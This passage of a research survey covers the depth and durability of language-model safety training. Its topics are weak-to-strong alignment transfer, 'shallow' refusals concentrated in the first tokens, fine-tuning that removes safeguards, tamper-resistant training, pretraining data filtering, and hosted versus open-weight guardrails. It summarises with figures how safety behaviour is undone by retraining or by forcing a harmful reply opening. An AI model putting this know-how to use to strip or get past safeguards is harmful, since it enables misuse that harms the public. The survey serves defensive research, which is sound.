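In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using an early version that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best set of roughly 2,400 examples raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The score probably overstates the method's success somewhat, because the researchers picked the best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced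 the score. Still, this is a rare case of a weaker model improving the alignment of a stronger one at the scale of a commercial system. Sonnet 5 could see from the audit results which attempts had succeeded, so it did not have to judge the stronger model's work unaided.

### How similar alignment is across sizes

The change that alignment training makes to a small model often helps when applied to a larger one, which suggests that part of the effect is similar across sizes. If the effect were specific to each model, the transferred change would be little more than noise. The simplest explanation is that training mostly adjusts which kinds of reply a model favours, and that models of different sizes represent these kinds in comparable ways. The larger model can then add its own knowledge. The recipe results support a weaker claim, that models of different sizes respond to the same training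 in similar ways.

The shared part may be mostly style, such as clarity and politeness, which a small model can learn almost as well as a large one. The small model's change may contain little useful guidance about which technical requests are dangerous.

The evidence on preference extends from models with seven billion parameters to models with 70 billion, across several families. The evidence on refusal comes mainly from using a three-billion-parameter model to improve refusal in models about two and a half times its size, although Chawla and colleagues also report success with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhu and colleagues used models from only one family. The recipe study covers the widest range of safety behaviours, but the models in its reruns were at most 4.7 times the original size.

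None of these experiments gave the larger model work that the small one could not follow at all. Feng and colleagues found the small model's signal least reliable on text to which that model assigned low probability, and a much more capable system could produce a lot of such text.

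## How firmly safety behaviours hold, and what that means for guardrails

If a small model's alignment can make a larger model refuse more often, a small model might also make a larger one refuse less often. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues reported in 2024 that a much weaker model could undo safety behaviour in a larger open-weight model.

One explanation is that safety training changes what a model is disposed to do more than what it knows, that such a change can be small, and that someone with far less skill and computing power than the developer may be able to reverse a small change. Each claim is plausible, but the second does not follow automatically from the first, nor the third from the second.

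### Disposition and knowledge

Most of the evidence suggests that safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so anyone who wanted to reverse the training would not have to teach the model that knowledge again. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues, who found that later training changed a model's internal signal for refusal but kept its representations of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which described the usual effect of fine-tuning as a minimal "wrapper" on top of abilities that remain underneath.

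*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reaches a more cautious conclusion, that the evidence is compatible with this picture in selected models but too weak to establish that later training affects only style or that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

Base models already have some disposition to refuse harmful requests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave such requests to the base versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The models refused 48%, 35% and 16% of them. The researchers then searched each model for a small group of internal units that could produce refusals without the other candidate units, and found groups with less than 1% of the model's parameters. Each model refused every harmful request when the other candidate units were switched off, and none when this group was switched off instead.

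This split arises partly because the search rewarded the group for refusing and the remainder for complying. A group that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also score 100% on this test. Separate searches of the same model found different groups, which overlapped by only 26% on average, so refusal doesn't seem to have a single location. Still, the result fits the idea that safety training elicits and strengthens a disposition the base model already has, rather than teaching it a new one.

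### How small the change can be

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A safety-trained Llama 2 model began its replies to 96.1% of harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

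The researchers then had base models with no safety training continue from the words "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learnt from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve much of its effect by changing only how a reply begins. When Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of safety-trained and base models at each token of harmful answers, they found most of the difference in the first few tokens.

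One can write the probability of a harmful reply as a product:

$$
P(\text{harmful reply})=P(\text{harmful opening})\times P(\text{harmful continuation}\mid\text{harmful opening})
$$

Suppose safety training lowers the probability that a reply starts badly to 0.001, but leaves the probability that it then goes on badly at 0.9. The probability of both is 0.0009, so the model looks very safe in ordinary tests. But if a reply starts badly for any reason, it will probably go on badly. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Deep alignment would also lower the probability that a reply goes on badly after a bad start.

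Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse partway through a harmful reply. People who write example replies don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful reply, so training has almost no harmful replies to correct partway through. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to models' general tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written. It argues that training should link recognising harm to recovering from it at any point in the reply.

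Models' recognition of harm does seem to last. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state still indicates harm far into a harmful answer, and more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is faint when read at the text of the answer, but it becomes clear if one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the internal state there. The disposition to stop is therefore shallow, but a defence can use the recognition that remains.

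Strengthening a safety behaviour can also take very little data. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) make a teacher from the model itself by pushing its internal state towards refusal. They then train the original model to match only the probabilities this teacher gives to 50 tokens associated with refusing. The training uses 100 harmful requests and no general-purpose data.

For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average rate of unsafe replies across seven benchmarks fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and its average score on general abilities barely changed. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rate fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. All the models had already had safety training, so the experiment measures how little it takes to adjust an existing safety behaviour, not to create one.

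### Whether a small change is easy to reverse

A small change could still be hard to undo, for instance if many parts of the network could each produce the same behaviour. Yu and colleagues found refusal groups with little overlap, which is some evidence of this redundancy.

Ordinary safety training has been easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from earlier work that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently reverse even techniques designed to resist tampering. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 model to summarise everyday conversations, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same fine-tuning raised a Gemma model's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so the fragility varies between models.

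Someone reversing a model's safety training only has to indicate which of its existing dispositions the model should favour, as a weak supervisor does when bringing out good behaviour. They don't need to be as capable as the developer or the model.

The argument mostly holds for the open models that researchers have tested. But it describes the usual result of current training, and developers could change that result at any of the three steps. They could make the change in disposition larger or more widely spread, make it resist further training, or remove the knowledge so that a change in disposition matters less.

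### Making refusals reach further into a reply

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the safety training of the Llama 2 model with what they call safety recovery examples.

1. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal.
2. Half the time, the model learnt to refuse straight away. The other half, it saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learnt to break off and refuse.
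3. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own original answers, so that it would stay useful.

When a reply had already begun harmfully, the original model continued with harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on how far the reply had gone. The retrained model did so in 3% to 5%. It was slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also lost less of its safety than the original during harmless fine-tuning, but deliberate training on harmful examples could still undo that safety.

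The order of the training examples may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents preference data to the model in stages. This suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly over the whole reply as standard preference training did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

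In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) spread safety behaviour over more of the network. Their method identifies the units that refusal depends on most, gradually switches them off during training, and trains the rest of the model to keep refusing. They report that some attacks succeeded up to 90% less often, across four models from three companies. However, they exclude harmful retraining from the threats they consider.

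Yu and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They confine safety training to one of the small groups of units they found, to avoid disturbing the rest of the model. Compared with training the whole model, this lowered the average attack success rate by 2.3 and 6.5 percentage points with two standard training methods, and reduced over-refusal. Concentrating safety in a few units protects the model's other abilities, but it could also leave the model more dependent on those units.

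None of this establishes how deep safety training ought to go. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, offer a first theoretical answer. They treat a reply as a series of moves between states, some of which are refusals. Training adjusts the probabilities of these moves, and each adjustment is smaller than the last by a factor $\gamma$. A refusal is secure once the probability of leaving it is at most $\delta$. If the adjustments are large enough, this takes more than

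$$
T=\frac{\log\big(\delta(1-\gamma)\big)}{\log\gamma}-1
$$

adjustments. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, $T$ is about 64.6, so 65 are enough. The deepest position at which refusals become secure then depends on the size of the adjustments.

The theory simplifies a great deal by assuming that fine-tuning works like these adjustments and that a model never leaves a refusal once it has begun one. Kao and colleagues note that the term for the direction of training can represent either a defender's preference for refusal or an attacker's preference against it. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that training towards refusal is more permanent than training away from it.

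### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to help safeguards survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called TAR, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker during training. TAR can be used for safeguards that restrict dangerous knowledge.

1. The developer starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, which suppresses the knowledge but would not survive retraining.
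2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to recover the knowledge.
3. The developer measures how far the attacker got and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. The process repeats 750 times with varied attacks.

The training minimises

$$
\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)
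$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The first term is low if the model is still safe after an attack, and the second is low if it still handles ordinary text as it did before. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the two.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's error large, it learnt to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. Training the model instead to stay maximally uncertain about the dangerous material hindered the attacker throughout the attack.

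The tests of TAR used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. Random guessing scores 25% on these questions. The figures after retraining are averages over up to 26 attacks.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before retraining | TAR after retraining | Best other defence after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
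| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

The model's accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, which is a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model. The averages also make the defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can try several approaches and keep the one that works. TAR was less reliable against some kinds of retraining that it had not been trained to resist.

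TAR protected refusals much less well. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 72.5% of the time against an ordinary safety-trained model and 63.9% against the TAR version (61.7% in the paper's text). This fits the distinction between knowledge and disposition, because a model that refuses still has the ability to answer, while one that can't retrieve a fact needs to relearn it.

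Later evaluations of TAR were less favourable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against relying too much on such methods in their current state. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR as a comparison, partly because two later evaluations had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, led to garbled text and damaged unrelated abilities.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) extends the earlier re-evaluation from two defences to six and concludes that they erode under continued training. It cites the advice that testers should check that doubling an attack's length does not make it more successful, since most attackers who can make 100 attempts can also make 1,000. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, measures a model's safety throughout retraining. Testing only before and after would give the same score to a defence that holds for most of the attack and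 one that fails at once.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues kept dangerous knowledge out of models from the start by removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on the filtered data and some on ordinary data.

The filter has up to two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list, which caught 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. Running the classifier would have added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

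The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge and common sense. On questions about the filtered subject, they scored near chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models lasted more than ten times longer under this training than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly disabled one of the leading alternative safeguards.

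Filtering training data works because elicitation can only bring out knowledge the model already has. If the model lacks that knowledge, an attacker has to teach it, which requires good material, more computing power and a way to check whether the model has learned it.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, called circuit breaking, helped with this. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text, and the resulting model had trouble using a passage even when it contained the answer. But no combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information. They point out that someone with such a search tool could read the results directly, which limits how much the model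 adds.

They also tried teaching the model false information about the subject, hoping to make the truth harder to restore. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false texts still made them familiar with the vocabulary.

It is uncertain how well the result would apply to the most capable models. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original biology test, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess, but the unfiltered model still had limited knowledge to lose. A much stronger model might infer missing facts from the related science that a filter leaves in.

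Filtering also suits some harms better than others. Detailed knowledge of a pathogen appears in a fairly small and recognisable set of documents. Writing a fraudulent email takes little more than ordinary fluency, which no developer could filter out. Nor could developers filter out deception, since a model needs to understand lying to follow a novel or a court case. For these harms, developers still depend on the model's disposition or on controls outside it.

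### The objection that retraining was always possible

One could object that a weak model's influence adds no new risk. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can retrain it, and researchers knew before 2024 that a little retraining could remove refusals. On this view, the finding changes only how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard.

This is largely right, but the cost of tampering matters because it determines who can do it. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker will not spend a large share of what pretraining cost, since for that much the attacker could train a model without safeguards. A useful defence therefore has to make tampering expensive compared with training such a model, but need not make it impossible.

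Current defences are a long way from that standard. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, estimates that the 10,000-step test in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. The filtered models passed, but an attacker with a few thousand dollars could train them for far more steps. Larger models cost more to retrain per step, but the post's author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size. It is therefore not yet clear whether tampering will become harder or easier as open-weight models grow.

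Only one person has to do the work of removing a model's safeguards, because they can also publish the altered version for others to download for free. A safeguard that stops 99% of people from altering a model may therefore delay misuse without preventing it, unless the remaining 1% have a reason to keep their version private.

The finding does add something to the question of supervision. The evidence gives little support to the idea that a more capable model's better understanding of harm protects its good behaviour from a less capable influence.

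### Open-weight and hosted models

Developers who keep a model on their own servers have other guardrails. They can control who has access, filter requests and replies, monitor for misuse, and withdraw or correct the model if something goes wrong. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access limits and filters do not work for open-weight models, because users can run the model directly. Developers also can't recall downloaded copies.

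This changes which safeguards are worth building. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts technical safeguards by stage, from the choice of training data through training, evaluation and deployment to monitoring after release. A weakness at an early stage may be tolerable in a hosted model if a later stage compensates for it, but most of an open-weight model's protection has to come from the stages before release.

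Hosting also makes it possible to protect fine-tuning itself. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, and the host controls how that training works. Qi and colleagues designed a training rule for this situation that holds the first five tokens of a reply close to the original model. It multiplies the usual push on each token by

$$
w_t=\frac{2}{1+\left(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{aligned}}\right)^{\beta_t}}
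$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the probability that the original model gave the token, $\pi_\theta$ is its current probability, and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the rule holds that position. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. Suppose the training data have made a token ten times as likely as before. For the second to fifth tokens, where $\beta_t=2$, the weight has dropped to about 0.02, so training hardly pushes any further. For later tokens, where $\beta_t=0.1$, it is still about 0.89.

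After retraining on harmful examples, the Llama 2 model gave harmful replies 88.9% of the time under ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% under this rule. The rule only slightly reduced performance on most legitimate tasks. The score for summarising conversations fell from 51.7 to 50.1, though accuracy on school mathematics fell more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. The rule does not protect an open-weight model, because whoever trains the model can leave the rule out.

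A host could also check a model's internal signs of harm partway through a reply, as *Any-Depth Alignment* proposes, and stop the reply if it finds any. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model on filtered data and giving only trusted users access to a separate database of sensitive information.

Hosted models also have weaknesses. People still find prompts that get past their safety training, and outside filters make mistakes. Anyone who stole the parameters would be in the same position as the user of an open-weight model, so a host's guardrails also depend on keeping the parameters secure.

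Developers' published practices partly reflect these differences. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its hosted model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training obtain dangerous weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models adversarially to test what others might turn them into, and reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

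That kind of test fits the evidence on open-weight models best, because it measures how dangerous the model would be without its refusals, rather than assuming they will survive release. But the result depends on how hard the testers try, and it can go out of date as retraining methods improve. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public sign in mid-2025 that the leading developers of open-weight models tested them thoroughly in this way. Several developers have said that they filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

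The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of these safeguards among the main gaps in the evidence. Developers have started to use tamper-resistant training and data filtering in released models, but it is still hard to measure how well either would withstand a determined attacker.

A developer has to weigh this uncertainty against the benefits of open release, including outside scrutiny and wider access to the technology. Much of the research on weak supervision and on the depth of safety training needed models whose parameters researchers could inspect and change. The case for publishing a model's parameters is strongest when the model would do little harm even without its refusals. If a model would be dangerous without them, safety training protects much better on the developer's own servers, where other guardrails can catch some of its failures.
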